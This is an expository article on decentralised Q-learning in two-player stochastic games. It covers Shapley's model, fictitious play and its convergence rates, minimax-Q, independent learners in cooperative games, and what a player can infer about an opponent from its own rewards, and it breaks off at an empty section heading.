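# Decentralised Q-learning in two-player stochastic games with unseen opponent actions

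## The game and what each player sees

In decentralised Q-learning, two players can learn to play against each other without seeing each other's actions. A player may be a person, a firm or a computer program. Each keeps a table of estimates of how good each of its own actions is in each situation, updates the table after every reward, and tends to choose the actions with higher estimates. This method comes from reinforcement learning, the study of how an agent can learn good behaviour by trial and error. Game theory is used to study what strategies two such learners end up with, and in particular whether they reach an equilibrium, a pair of strategies from which neither player gains by changing its own strategy alone.

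The players play a stochastic game, also known as a Markov game. Lloyd Shapley introduced the model in *Stochastic Games* (1953), and most of the definitions below come from that paper.

### The model

A two-player stochastic game has a finite set of states and a finite set of actions for each player, and runs for infinitely many stages. At each stage, both players see the current state s, then simultaneously choose actions, a for player 1 and b for player 2. The state and the two actions determine player 1's reward r(s, a, b), player 2's reward, and the probability p(s′ | s, a, b) that the next state is s′. Because actions affect the next state, a player may have good reason to accept a low reward now to reach a better state. This differs from a repeated game, where the players face the same one-shot game at every stage and an action affects only the rewards and what the players learn from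 it.

Each player wants to maximise the expected weighted sum of its rewards, where a reward k stages ahead has weight γ^k and the discount factor γ is between 0 and 1. Shapley's original game had some chance of ending after every stage instead of a discount factor, as Kalogiannis (2021) explains in *Shapley's Stochastic Games*, a set of lecture notes on the proof. The two versions are equivalent because a game that stops with probability 1 − γ after each stage has the same expected total reward as an endless game with discount factor γ.

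In a zero-sum game, player 2's reward is always the negative of player 1's. The strongest results on learning without seeing the opponent's actions are for zero-sum games, and the running example is a small one with two states and a discount factor of 0.5. In each state, each player shows heads or tails, and the outcome depends only on whether their choices match.

| State | Actions | Reward to player 1 | Chance that state 1 is next | Chance that state 2 is next |
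|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | match | 1 | 3/4 | 1/4 |
| 1 | mismatch | −1 | 1/4 | 3/4 |
| 2 | match | 2 | 1/2 | 1/2 |
| 2 | mismatch | 0 | 1/2 | 1/2 |

Player 1 wants to match and player 2 wants to avoid a match. State 2 is better for player 1, whose rewards there are 2 and 0 instead of 1 and −1. So a match in state 1 has a drawback for player 1 that the immediate reward of 1 doesn't reflect, because it makes the game likely to stay in state 1.

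### Strategies and equilibrium

A mixed strategy assigns a probability to each action. It is stationary if those probabilities depend only on the current state. Player 1 takes action a in state s with probability π(a | s), and player 2 takes action b with probability σ(b | s). The pair (π, σ) is a Nash equilibrium if neither player can raise its expected discounted total by switching to another strategy while the other player's strategy stays fixed. It is an ε-Nash equilibrium if no such switch raises a player's total by more than ε.

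Every discounted stochastic game with finitely many states and actions has a Nash equilibrium in stationary strategies. Shapley proved this for two-player zero-sum games; Fink and Takahashi independently extended it to general rewards in 1964, according to the survey *Independent Learning in Stochastic Games* (Ozdaglar, Sayin and Zhang, 2021).

Zero-sum games have a further property that makes them much easier to learn. Each has a minimax value, which is both the largest expected total that player 1 can guarantee whatever player 2 does and the smallest to which player 2 can limit player 1. Sayin, Parise and Ozdaglar (2020) point out in *Fictitious Play in Zero-Sum Stochastic Games* that any equilibria of a game all give the same values. Two learners who have never communicated therefore have a single set of values to learn, even if more than one pair of strategies would produce it.

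### Three functions

The rest of the theory rests on three functions, given here for player 1; player 2 has its own versions. For a given pair of strategies they are:

- the value function, v(s) = Σ_a π(a | s) q(s, a), the expected discounted payoff from state s onward;
- the global Q-function, Q(s, a, b) = r(s, a, b) + γ Σ_s′ p(s′ | s, a, b) v(s′), the payoff when the players take a and b now and follow their strategies afterwards;
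- the local Q-function, q(s, a) = Σ_b σ(b | s) Q(s, a, b), the average of the global Q-function over what the opponent might do.

These are the definitions in *Decentralized Q-Learning in Zero-sum Markov Games* (Sayin, Zhang and colleagues, 2021), which introduced the decentralised algorithm. *Actor-Dual-Critic Dynamics for Zero-sum and Identical-Interest Stochastic Games* (Donmez, Arslantas and Sayin, 2026) still uses the same v and q. Although v depends on q, q on Q, and Q on v, exactly one set of numbers satisfies all three equations because γ is below 1. Some papers, including the 2020 one on fictitious play, define v(s) as the payoff from player 1's best action instead of its actual mixture. The two definitions agree at an equilibrium.

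The local Q-function is the important one for a player who cannot see the opponent's actions. Player 1 can find a best response in state s by knowing only which of its own actions has the largest q(s, a). The opponent's strategy affects that choice only through these values.

### Stage games and Shapley's iteration

Suppose the players know the correct value v of every state. In each state they then face a one-shot game, called the stage game, whose payoffs Q(s, a, b) include the value of future play. Shapley showed that solving every stage game solves the stochastic game, provided the value of each stage game equals the v assumed for that state.

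Minimax value iteration finds such values by repetition:

1. Start with any guess for v.
2. In each state, fill in the payoff matrix r(s, a, b) + γ Σ_s′ p(s′ | s, a, b) v(s′).
3. Compute the minimax value of each matrix, take these as the new v, and go back to step 2.

The iteration converges because each round shrinks the error in v. If no entry of a matrix changes by more than d, its minimax value changes by at most d. An error of size d in v is multiplied by γ before it enters the matrices, so each round leaves an error of at most γd. A map with this property is called a contraction, and it has exactly one fixed point. Kalogiannis's notes also give a bound for cutting the game off after t stages, which changes its value by at most γ^t M / (1 − γ), where M is the largest reward in absolute size. In the example M is 2, so the stages after the tenth change the value by less than 0.004.

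The example is easy to solve by hand. Each stage game has only two payoffs, one for any match and one for any mismatch. A player who shows heads and tails with equal probability gets the average of the two payoffs whatever the other player does, so that average is the minimax value, and mixing evenly is optimal for both players. Starting from the guess (0, 0) for states 1 and 2, the iteration gives (0, 1), then (0.25, 1.25), then (0.375, 1.375), and the remaining error halves with each further step.

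The limit follows from two equations. Under even mixing the average reward is 0 in state 1 and 1 in state 2, and the next state is 1 or 2 with equal odds from either. Hence

v(1) = 0 + 0.5 × (v(1) + v(2)) / 2

v(2) = 1 + 0.5 × (v(1) + v(2)) / 2

and the solution is v(1) = 0.5 and v(2) = 1.5. Putting these back into the global Q-function gives the stage payoffs in state 1:

match: 1 + 0.5 × (3/4 × 0.5 + 1/4 × 1.5) = 1.375

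mismatch: −1 + 0.5 × (1/4 × 0.5 + 3/4 × 1.5) = −0.375

In state 2 they are 2.5 and 0.5. The gap between match and mismatch in state 1 is 1.75, less than the gap of 2 in the immediate rewards, because a match reduces later rewards.

A player's own Q-values carry information about the opponent. If the continuation values stay at 0.5 and 1.5 and player 2 shows heads in state 1 with probability 0.8, player 1's local Q-value is 0.8 × 1.375 − 0.2 × 0.375 = 1.025 for heads and 0.2 × 1.375 − 0.8 × 0.375 = −0.025 for tails. If player 2 mixed evenly, both would be 0.5. Player 1 can therefore respond correctly, by showing heads, without learning that the probability is 0.8.

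No comparable iteration exists for games that are not zero-sum. As Ozdaglar and colleagues note, a one-shot game with general payoffs can have several equilibria with different payoffs, so step 3 does not give a single number.

### Q-learning with one player

Shapley's iteration requires the rewards and the transition probabilities. Q-learning does without both, but its original form is for one player. A stochastic game with a single player is a Markov decision process, the standard model of reinforcement learning. The learner keeps an estimate q(s, a) for every state and action. After taking action a in state s, receiving reward r and arriving in state s′, it changes one entry:

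q(s, a) ← q(s, a) + α [ r + γ max_a′ q(s′, a′) − q(s, a) ]

The first two terms in the bracket are the reward just received and the discounted value of the best action in the new state. Their sum is a new estimate of the action's value, and the step size α, between 0 and 1, sets how far the old entry moves towards that estimate.

Watkins and Dayan (1992), in *Q-Learning*, proved that the entries converge to the optimal values with probability 1 if the rewards are bounded and the learner tries every action in every state infinitely often. The proof also requires the step sizes for each entry to have an infinite sum, so that the learner can overcome a bad starting guess, and a finite sum of squares, so that the noise averages out. Step sizes of 1, 1/2, 1/3 and so on satisfy both conditions.

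Watkins and Dayan's proof represents each experience as a card recording the state, action, reward, next state and step size, with the newest card on top of the deck. To simulate an action in a state, one goes down the deck to the first card with that state and action. With probability α, the card's step size, one replays its reward and transition and continues with only the cards beneath it. Otherwise, one discards the card and searches further down. Watkins and Dayan showed that the learner's current Q-table contains exactly the optimal values for this card game, and that the game comes to resemble the real process as the deck grows. The second result depends on every card being a sample from the same process, so the mean reward for an action in a state and the probabilities of the next state must not change over time.

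### What a second learner changes

This argument still holds with an opponent, as long as the opponent's strategy stays the same. Deng, Li and colleagues (2022) explain in *On the complexity of computing Markov perfect equilibrium in general-sum stochastic games* that, once the opponent's strategy σ is given, the expected reward and the transition probabilities depend only on the state and the player's own action. Player 1 then faces an ordinary Markov decision process, with the opponent as part of the environment.

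In the example, let player 2 show heads in state 1 with probability y. If player 1 shows heads there, its expected reward is 2y − 1, and the game stays in state 1 with probability 1/4 + y/2. At y = 0.8, the expected reward is 0.6 and the probability of staying is 0.65; at y = 0.2, they are −0.6 and 0.35. Both values are constant while y is constant. When player 2 is also learning, y changes, so player 1's old experiences reflect an expected reward and transition probability that no longer apply.

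Player 1 can lose a lot by treating a learning opponent as a stationary environment. Suppose that player 2 always shows heads in both states. Using Q-learning, player 1 will learn to show heads as well, which is worth 16/7 (about 2.29) from state 1, far above the minimax value of 0.5. If player 2 is also learning, it will eventually find that tails pays better. Once it has switched permanently to tails, the same policy is worth −4/3 to player 1. Player 1 must then relearn its Q-values, and by then player 2 has a reason to switch again. Donmez and colleagues warn that ignoring the opponent's learning in this way can lead to such instability.

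There are two further problems. The first is that stage payoffs in a stochastic game include v, which depends on how both players will act later, so the stage games change as the strategies do, whereas the payoffs in a repeated game are fixed. Sayin and colleagues' 2021 paper gives this as the reason why convergence results for repeated games do not simply carry over. The second is the maximum in the update rule. A player who always takes the action with the highest entry plays either heads or tails with certainty, but equilibrium in the example requires an even mixture.

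### Three levels of information

How a player can cope with this depends on what it sees. Ozdaglar and colleagues distinguish three settings. In all three, a player does not know the opponent's rewards, or even that the game is zero-sum.

| | Knowing the game | Seeing the opponent's actions | Seeing only one's own side |
|---|---|---|---|
| Own reward function and transition odds | known | unknown | unknown |
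| Opponent's actions | seen | seen | unseen |
| State, own action, own reward | seen | seen | seen |
| Q-function the player can estimate directly | global | global | local |

A player who knows the game needs to learn only the opponent's strategy, and can estimate it by counting the opponent's past actions. In fictitious play, each player best-responds to these observed frequencies. A player who sees the opponent's actions but does not know the game can still count them, and can also learn Q(s, a, b) from experience because it knows which entry each reward belongs to.

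A player who sees only its own side observes the state, its own action and its own reward, and may not know that there is an opponent. A learning rule that uses only these observations is called payoff-based. *On the Fragility of Efficiency* (2026) defines such a rule for repeated games as a function from the player's own past actions and payoffs to its next mixed strategy. In a stochastic game, the function also takes the observed states as input.

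Game theorists call a learning rule uncoupled if it does not depend on the other player's payoffs. It may still depend on the other player's actions, as fictitious play does. A radically uncoupled rule depends on neither the other player's payoffs nor their actions.

In this small example, a player who knows the reward table can infer the opponent's action from the reward. If the player shows heads in state 1 and receives 1, the opponent must have shown heads too. A payoff-based learner does not have the table. In larger games even the table may not be enough, because many opposing actions may yield the same reward. Donmez and colleagues also allow random noise in the rewards.

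What such a player learns about its surroundings depends on both the game and the opponent. Chu, Gao and Zhang (2026), in *Learning under Opponent Unawareness in Linear-Quadratic Stochastic Games*, study firms that see the market price and their own output but not their rivals'. Each firm fits a model of price movements that leaves out its rivals and treats their influence as noise. Player 1 in the example is in the same position. If it measures how often showing heads in state 1 leads back to state 1, it will arrive at 1/4 + y/2, which depends on player 2's strategy as well as the rules. When this frequency starts to drift, player 1 cannot tell from a few observations whether player 2 has changed its strategy or the last few draws were unusual.

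## Fictitious play and the first Q-learners in games, 1951–1998

Fictitious play, in which a player best-responds to the observed frequencies of the opponent's past actions, began as a method for computing solutions to games. George Brown's *Some Notes on Computation of Games Solutions* (1949) described iterative methods for solving games on a digital computer, and he published fictitious play under its present name in 1951.

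The method is for a game with fixed payoffs that the players repeat many times. Suppose that in t rounds player 2 has taken action b N(b) times. Before the next round, player 1 does the following:

1. It sets its belief about player 2 to σ̂(b) = N(b) / t.
2. It computes the expected payoff of each of its own actions, u(a) = Σ_b σ̂(b) r(a, b).
3. It plays the action with the largest u(a).

Player 2 does the same with player 1's counts. Each observation moves the belief a fraction 1/(t + 1) of the way towards the latest action, so the belief update has the same form as a Q-learning update with a shrinking step size.

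The table shows ten rounds of matching pennies with payoffs of 1 and −1, the immediate rewards in state 1 of the running example. Player 1 again wants to match, and both players choose heads when their two actions look equally good. The counts are from before each round, with heads listed first.

| Round | Player 2's past actions | Player 1 plays | Player 1's past actions | Player 2 plays |
|---|---|---|---|---|
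| 1 | 0, 0 | heads | 0, 0 | heads |
| 2 | 1, 0 | heads | 1, 0 | tails |
| 3 | 1, 1 | heads | 2, 0 | tails |
| 4 | 1, 2 | tails | 3, 0 | tails |
| 5 | 1, 3 | tails | 3, 1 | tails |
| 6 | 1, 4 | tails | 3, 2 | tails |
| 7 | 1, 5 | tails | 3, 3 | heads |
| 8 | 2, 5 | tails | 3, 4 | heads |
| 9 | 3, 5 | tails | 3, 5 | heads |
| 10 | 4, 5 | tails | 3, 6 | heads |

Player 1 shows heads three times and then tails seven times. If the players carry on, it shows heads 11 times, tails 15 times and heads 19 times. It never settles on one action, but its overall frequency of heads converges to the equilibrium frequency of 50%. The extremes of each swing are 30% after round 10, 67% after round 21, 39% after round 36 and 60% after round 55. Neither player ever randomises, so an opponent who knew the rule, including how it breaks ties, could predict every action and win every round.

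Brown's own version differs slightly from this one because the players update their beliefs in turn, so one of them responds to counts that already include the other's latest action (Berger, 2007, *Brown's Original Fictitious Play*). Most later work has both players update at once.

### Where the frequencies converge

Robinson (1951), in *An Iterative Method of Solving a Game*, proved Brown's conjecture that fictitious play solves every finite two-player zero-sum game. The proof tracks two bounds on the value of the game. The upper bound is player 1's best average payoff against player 2's past actions. The lower bound is the average payoff that player 1's past actions would have earned against player 2's best reply to them. After round 10 in the example, player 2 has played heads and tails five times each, so the upper bound is 0. Player 1 has played three heads and seven tails, to which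 player 2's best reply is heads, so the lower bound is −0.4. The difference between the bounds, here 0.4, is the duality gap, which is zero exactly when the players' action frequencies form an equilibrium.

Robinson showed by induction on the size of the payoff matrix that the gap goes to zero. She divided the rounds into long blocks of equal length. If some action is never a best response during a block, the players are in effect playing a smaller game, for which the theorem already holds, and the unaveraged gap (the gap times the number of rounds) grows by only a small amount per round. If every action is a best response at some time in the block, no action's running total can be far behind the others at the end of the block. The unaveraged gap is then at most a constant times the block length, however many rounds came before. In both cases it becomes negligible when divided by the total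 number of rounds. The argument works for both simultaneous and alternating updates, and in Robinson's numerical examples the alternating version appeared to converge faster.

If a game has several equilibria, the theorem guarantees only that the frequencies approach the set of equilibria. *Zero-Sum Fictitious Play Cannot Converge to a Point* (2026) proves that, under certain conditions, they cannot converge to any point in the interior of one player's equilibrium set.

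Monderer and Shapley proved in 1996 that fictitious play also works in common-interest games, where both players always receive the same reward. *The Dynamics of Reinforcement Learning in Cooperative Multiagent Systems* (Claus and Boutilier, 1998) states the result for players who choose at random between tied best responses. The tie-breaking rule matters. Suppose both players receive 1 if they match and 0 otherwise, and player 1 starts with heads and player 2 with tails. Each then switches to what the other has just played, so they fail to match again, and their counts are tied. If they break the tie by returning to their first actions, they will repeat this forever. Both frequencies converge to 50%, which is an equilibrium with an expected payoff of 0.5, but the players receive 0 in every round. With random tie-breaking, they have an even chance of matching at each tie, and once they match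 there, they keep matching. Brown's alternating version avoids this cycle because player 2 responds to player 1's first action.

Outside these classes the frequencies may never converge. Shapley found the standard counterexample in 1964, a variant of rock-paper-scissors that is not zero-sum. Player 1 chooses a, b or c, and player 2 chooses A, B or C.

| Actions chosen | Payoff to player 1 | Payoff to player 2 |
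|---|---|---|
| The same letter | 0 | 0 |
| (a, B), (b, C) or (c, A) | 2 | 1 |
| (a, C), (b, A) or (c, B) | 1 | 2 |

The only equilibrium of Shapley's game is for both players to choose each action with probability 1/3. Starting from (a, B), fictitious play moves to (a, C), because C is player 2's best response to a, and then to (b, C), (b, A), (c, A), (c, B) and back to (a, B). Each stay lasts roughly two and a half times as long as the one before, so the latest stay always makes up more than half of the history, and the action frequencies keep circling the equilibrium at a distance. In matching pennies, the runs get longer by only four rounds each time, so a single run makes up a shrinking share of the history.

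### How fast it converges

In 1958, Shapiro used Robinson's proof to show that the gap after t rounds is at most of order t^(−1/(m+n−2)), where m and n are the players' numbers of actions (Abernethy, Lazarsfeld and Wibisono, 2026, *Arbitrarily Slow Polynomial Convergence of Fictitious Play*). This bound shrinks very slowly. If each player has ten actions, the exponent is −1/18. Samuel Karlin conjectured in 1959 that the true rate is t^(−1/2) in every zero-sum game, so halving the gap would take four times as many rounds.

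The conjecture is false, but disproving it took more than half a century. Daskalakis and Pan disproved a strong form in 2014 with an n-by-n game in which the gap shrinks only like t^(−1/n), but their construction needs an adversary to choose between tied best responses. Abernethy, Lai and Wibisono showed in 2021 that fictitious play converges at Karlin's rate in the same game if each player breaks ties in a fixed order. Their result covers all games whose payoff matrix has positive entries on the diagonal and zeros elsewhere. This includes matching pennies after adding 1 to every payoff, which leaves the best responses unchanged.

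*Tie-breaking Agnostic Lower Bound for Fictitious Play* (Wang, 2025) gives a game with ten actions per player in which the gap shrinks only like t^(−1/3), with no ties after the first round. The game contains three linked copies of rock-paper-scissors. In ordinary rock-paper-scissors, fictitious play repeats actions in runs of 1, 3, 5, 7 and so on, so after q runs about q² rounds have passed, while the highest running total has grown in proportion to q. The gap is proportional to that total divided by the number of rounds, so it shrinks like 1/q, or t^(−1/2). In Wang's game, play stays within one copy for a long phase before moving to the next, and the payoffs linking the copies undo the progress made in earlier phases. The highest total therefore grows as if fictitious play had restarted in every phase. After k phases, the total is of order k² and the number of rounds is of order k³, so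 the gap is of order 1/k, or t^(−1/3).

Abernethy and colleagues extended this in November 2026 to every exponent of the form 1/k, so no single polynomial rate holds for all zero-sum games, even without ties. They start from rock-paper-scissors and repeatedly add actions that make play repeat longer and longer stretches of its earlier course. With 20 actions per player, the gap shrinks like t^(−1/4), so halving it takes 16 times as many rounds; with 76 actions, it shrinks like t^(−1/8), and halving it takes 256 times as many. They also formalised the proof in Lean, a language for computer-checked mathematics. It is still unknown which games have Karlin's rate and how slow convergence can be in a game of a given size.

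The slowness comes from moving in discrete steps. If the players adjust their frequencies continuously, the gap shrinks like 1/T after time T, a result that *Do Not Discretize, Optimize* (2026) credits to Harris in 1998. All these rates are for players who know their payoffs and see every action, so slow convergence of a payoff-based rule is not alone evidence that missing information is the cause.

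### Smooth fictitious play

In ordinary fictitious play, a tiny change in beliefs can switch a player from always showing heads to always showing tails. Smooth fictitious play keeps the counting but replaces the best response with a smoothed one. The usual choice is the softmax, or Boltzmann, formula:

π(a) = exp(u(a)/τ) / Σ_a′ exp(u(a′)/τ)

Here u(a) is the expected payoff against the observed frequencies, as before, and τ is the temperature. Suppose player 1 in matching pennies believes that player 2 shows heads 60% of the time. The expected payoff is then 0.2 for heads and −0.2 for tails. Player 1 shows heads with probability 0.60 when τ = 1 and 0.98 when τ = 0.1. As τ goes to zero, the rule becomes ordinary fictitious play.

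The players now randomise, and their strategies change gradually with their beliefs, so the strategies can converge as well as the frequencies. Hofbauer and Sandholm proved in 2002 that this happens in two-player zero-sum games. The limit is a Nash distribution, in which each player's strategy is the smoothed best response to the other's. In matching pennies this is the even mixture at every temperature, but in most games it differs from a Nash equilibrium, and the difference disappears only as the temperature falls.

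Smoothing also helps a player who does not know the payoffs. Such a player learns about an action only by taking it, and the softmax formula gives every action a positive probability. Early researchers who applied Q-learning to games used the same formula with estimated Q-values in place of u(a).

### Minimax-Q and the table of joint actions

Fictitious play in the forms above has a single fixed payoff matrix and no states. Littman (1994), in *Markov games as a framework for multi-agent reinforcement learning*, took a different route to zero-sum stochastic games, combining Q-learning with Shapley's iteration. In the resulting algorithm, minimax-Q, a player estimates the global Q-function. After the players take actions a and b in state s and the game moves to s′, it makes the update

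Q(s, a, b) ← Q(s, a, b) + α [ r + γ v(s′) − Q(s, a, b) ]

and then recomputes the value of s as

v(s) = max_π min_b Σ_a π(a) Q(s, a, b)

The second line is the minimax value of the estimated stage game, and the mixture π that attains it becomes the player's strategy in s. Ordinary Q-learning would take the maximum over single actions here. Finding the best mixture means solving a linear program after every step, which Littman acknowledged to be computationally intensive.

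Minimax-Q needs no model of the opponent's strategy, but the player must see b to know which entry to update, and must store an entry for every pair of actions. The table is manageable with two players but grows exponentially with the number of players. With seven players and six actions each, a table of joint actions needs 6^7 = 279,936 entries per state, while separate tables for each player's own actions need 42 in all (Matignon, Laurent and Le Fort-Piat, 2012, *Independent reinforcement learners in cooperative Markov games*). Nash-Q, which Hu and Wellman later proposed for games that are not zero-sum, requires even more information, because each player must also track the other's rewards to compute an equilibrium of the stage game.

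Littman compared minimax-Q with ordinary Q-learning in a simple soccer game. Two players share a four-by-five grid, and each turn a player moves in one of four directions or stands still. A player scores by carrying the ball into the goal, and loses the ball by running into the other player. Littman trained two minimax-Q players and two Q-learners for a million steps each. One of each kind trained against an opponent that moved at random, and the other against a learner of its own kind. Littman then fixed the policies and tested each against a random player, a hand-written policy, and a challenger that used Q-learning to find weaknesses in the policy being tested.

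| Games won against | Minimax-Q, trained against random play | Minimax-Q, trained against minimax-Q | Q-learning, trained against random play | Q-learning, trained against Q-learning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random player | 99.3% | 99.3% | 99.4% | 99.5% |
| Hand-written policy | 48.1% | 53.7% | 26.1% | 76.3% |
| Its own challenger | 35.0% | 37.5% | 0% | 0% |

The Q-learner that had trained against another Q-learner did best against the hand-written policy, but Littman found that it had by chance learned a defence that was perfect against that opponent. Neither Q-learner scored against its challenger. An optimal policy would have broken even in the last row, so the minimax-Q players had not finished learning either.

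This is strong evidence against playing a fixed Q-learning policy in a competitive game, but weaker evidence that a player must see the opponent's actions. Littman's Q-learners differed from minimax-Q in two ways. They had no record of the opponent's actions, and they took a maximum where minimax-Q computes a mixed strategy. Littman attributed their defeat largely to the maximum, because it leads to a deterministic policy and every deterministic attack in this game has a perfect defence. The experiment did not include a learner that played a mixed strategy without seeing the opponent's actions.

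### Q-learners that ignored each other

Other researchers let Q-learners share an environment and treat each other as part of it. Tan (1993), in *Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, studied hunters chasing prey that moved at random on a grid. Each hunter saw the position of the nearest prey within a limited field of vision, and received a reward for a capture and a small penalty for every other move. When one hunter could capture prey alone, independent Q-learners did far better than hunters moving at random. Sharing policies or experiences sped up learning but did not improve final performance.

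Results were much worse when a capture required two hunters at or next to the prey. Each independent hunter tended to learn to approach a prey directly. They succeeded only when both happened to chase the same one, so their performance kept fluctuating. Tan then let each hunter see where its partner was. These hunters learned more slowly at first, because they had many more states to explore, but they soon overtook the independent ones. They also did better when there was only one prey, which suggests they had learned to approach it in a coordinated way.

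The independent hunters could not see part of the state. Knowing the partner's position fixed much of the problem, even though no hunter kept a table of joint actions. Players in a stochastic game as defined here already see the full state, so Tan's result provides little evidence about the effect of hiding only the other player's actions.

Claus and Boutilier isolated that disadvantage by removing the states. Their two players repeat a single common-interest game without knowing its payoffs. An independent learner keeps an estimate q(a) for each of its own actions and, after playing a, moves q(a) towards the reward received. A joint-action learner sees the other player's actions, estimates Q(a, b) for every pair, and counts the other's actions as in fictitious play. It values action a at Σ_b σ̂(b) Q(a, b). Both kinds of learner choose actions by the softmax formula with a falling temperature.

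In the simplest game the players earn 10 if they choose the same action and 0 otherwise. Independent learners coordinated quickly, settling on each of the two solutions in about half of 100 trials. Joint-action learners did only slightly better. Claus and Boutilier explain that observing the other player's actions makes little difference because a joint-action learner averages its joint-action Q-values over the frequencies of those actions before choosing. This average is nearly the same as the local Q-value that an independent learner estimates directly from its rewards.

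Both kinds of learner had trouble in games where a failure to coordinate is expensive. In the climbing game, both players receive the payoff in the chosen cell:

| | Left | Centre | Right |
|---|---|---|---|
| Top | 11 | −30 | 0 |
| Middle | −30 | 7 | 6 |
| Bottom | 0 | 0 | 5 |

The highest payoff is 11, but early in learning the players choose almost at random. Player 1 then averages −6.33 from top, −5.67 from middle and 1.67 from bottom, so the players first settle on bottom and right, for a payoff of 5. After some exploration, player 1 discovers that middle yields 6 against right, and player 2 then discovers that centre yields 7 against middle. They stay there because either player would get less by switching alone, and both would have to switch at once to reach 11.

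The size of this problem depends heavily on how the players explore. Claus and Boutilier also tried a penalty game with two solutions worth 10, a safe one worth 2, and a penalty when each player chooses its part of a different good solution. The larger the penalty, the more often their learners ended up with 2. But with carefully tuned exploration, Matignon and colleagues got independent Q-learners to a solution worth 10 in 97% of trials, even with a penalty of 100. In the climbing game, their learners reached the solution worth 11 in only 16% of trials, despite the tuning.

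Claus and Boutilier also state a theorem that both kinds of learner eventually reach an equilibrium in these games if they keep trying every action but explore less and less. They argue informally that once the players reach an equilibrium in which neither randomises, they would leave it only after several exploratory moves close together, which become less and less likely as exploration declines. The same decline can make the players very slow to leave a bad starting point.

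Seeing the other player's actions did help in choosing between equilibria. A joint-action learner stuck at a payoff of 2 in the penalty game can find a payoff of 10 in its table, and Claus and Boutilier led such learners to the better solution by giving extra weight to the best payoff each action could yield. Independent learners could also be improved in games without chance, although Claus and Boutilier had thought little could be done for them. In 2000, Lauer and Riedmiller proposed that a player ignore any reward that would lower its estimate, on the assumption that its partner was exploring. In Matignon and colleagues' tests, players using this rule reached the payoff of 11 in every trial of the climbing game without seeing each other's actions. When one of the payoffs varied at random, they reached it in only 7% of trials, because they mistook lucky rewards for the normal payoff.

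Claus and Boutilier expected their ideas to carry over to zero-sum games, since fictitious play converges there too. But their convergence argument relies on an equilibrium in which neither player randomises, and some zero-sum games, such as matching pennies, have no such equilibrium. In matching pennies, a Q-learner whose temperature falls to zero will end up showing the same side of the coin for long stretches, regardless of the other player's next move.

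## Inferring the opponent from rewards in a repeated game, 1998–2006

A payoff-based learner never sees the opponent's actions, but its average rewards depend on them. What those rewards reveal is easiest to work out in a repeated game, which has only one state, so that a fixed payoff matrix takes the place of the global Q-function. Let A be player 1's payoff matrix, with a row for each of its own actions and a column for each of player 2's, and let y be player 2's mixed strategy. If player 2 keeps to y, player 1's average rewards from its actions approach the local Q-values

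q = Ay

### When rewards reveal the strategy

Player 1 must know A to recover y from q. In matching pennies, A is [[1, −1], [−1, 1]]. Suppose player 1 has averaged 0.4 from heads and −0.4 from tails. Then y₁ − y₂ = 0.4, and since player 2's probabilities sum to 1, y = (0.7, 0.3). A player who does not know A cannot infer y, because the same averages would arise if player 2 always showed heads in a game with rewards of 0.4 for a match and −0.4 for a mismatch.

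Even a player who knows A may be unable to recover y. For example, if player 2 has a third action that always gives player 1 a reward of 0, so that A is [[1, −1, 0], [−1, 1, 0]], then the strategies (1/2, 1/2, 0) and (0, 0, 1) both give q = (0, 0). Player 1 therefore cannot use its average rewards to tell the two strategies apart.

Two strategies y and y′ give the same q exactly when A(y − y′) = 0. Since the entries of y − y′ sum to zero, player 1 can recover every possible strategy if and only if z = 0 is the only vector that satisfies Az = 0 and has entries summing to zero. Equivalently, the matrix formed by adding a row of ones to A must have rank equal to the number of player 2's actions. If player 1 has m actions, this matrix has m + 1 rows, so player 1 cannot identify every strategy of an opponent with more than m + 1 actions, whatever the payoffs.

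A player can sometimes learn more from individual rewards than from their averages. In the three-action game, if player 1 knows the matrix and receives 0, it can conclude that player 2 took the third action. But if the third action instead gives player 1 either 1 or −1 with equal probability, the average is still 0 and A is unchanged. Every reward is then equally likely to be 1 or −1 under both strategies, so player 1 cannot distinguish them however much data it collects.

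A rank condition also determines whether the reverse problem, recovering payoffs from strategies, can be solved. In *Decoding Rewards in Competitive Games* (2026), an observer sees two players' strategies at a Nash distribution and knows their payoffs except for d numbers, on which the payoffs depend linearly. The observer can determine these numbers if and only if a matrix built from the two strategies has rank d.

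However, player 1 needs only q to find a best response. In the three-action game, every response earns 0 against both of the strategies that player 1 cannot distinguish, so confusing them does not reduce its payoff. For a payoff-based learner, "inferring the opponent's strategy" means inferring how that strategy affects the learner's own payoffs. Knowing y becomes useful if the payoffs change, as they do in a stochastic game when continuation values change. A player who knows y and the new payoff matrix can recompute q immediately, while a player who knows only q must learn the new values from experience.

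### Reconstructing behaviour from local observations

Research on agent modelling tries to recover the opponent's behaviour itself. This is straightforward when the opponent's actions are visible and its strategy is fixed, because a model based on counts approaches the true strategy by the law of large numbers. *Consistent Opponent Modeling in Imperfect-Information Games* (2025) contrasts this with games such as poker, where a player often can't keep the right counts because it doesn't know which private cards the opponent held when it acted. Existing methods fail to model even fixed opponents accurately in small games of this kind. Albrecht and Stone's survey *Autonomous Agents Modelling Other Agents* (2017) found relatively little work on reconstructing policies from partial observations. Much of it assumed that the probability of each observation was known, which is similar to knowing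 A.

Later methods learn from examples how the learner's observations relate to other agents' behaviour. In *Agent Modelling under Partial Observability for Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Papoudakis, Christianos and Albrecht (2020) trained a neural network with two parts. An encoder compresses the learner's own observations and actions into a short vector, and a decoder is trained to reconstruct the other agents' observations and actions from that vector. After training, the learner discards the decoder and uses the vector as an extra input to its policy.

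The experiments used three simulated environments, each with ten fixed policies for the other agents. The learner's returns were closer to those of a learner that always saw the other agents' observations and actions than to those of a learner with no model. In a communication game, the network identified the other agent's action with more than 90% accuracy after ten steps.

But the network needed the other agents' true observations and actions during training, which a payoff-based player never sees. When Papoudakis and colleagues trained a version to predict only the learner's own observations and actions, it had the lowest returns of the variants they compared in the communication game. They also note that the other agents' actions must affect what the learner observes. Otherwise, the network can only learn an average over the possible opponents.

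More recent work has similar requirements. *Contrastive learning-based agent modeling for deep reinforcement learning* (2024) identifies other agents' policies from the learner's local observations, but those agents draw their policies from a predefined set. In *When Does Opponent Modeling Pay Off?*, Petran and Edelkamp (2026) had two agents compete for food on a grid while seeing only their surroundings. One agent used a network that predicted where the other was heading. The network was trained on records of the opponent's true positions and rewards, which the agent did not see during play. Where training succeeded, this agent earned at least 95% of the game's value, against 77–88% for ordinary deep Q-learning on the map with more scattered food. The advantage disappeared against an opponent that followed the learner.

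These methods suit a designer who can record both sides during training but must later act on one side's information. A player who has only its own rewards needs a rule that works with q directly.

### Individual Q-learning

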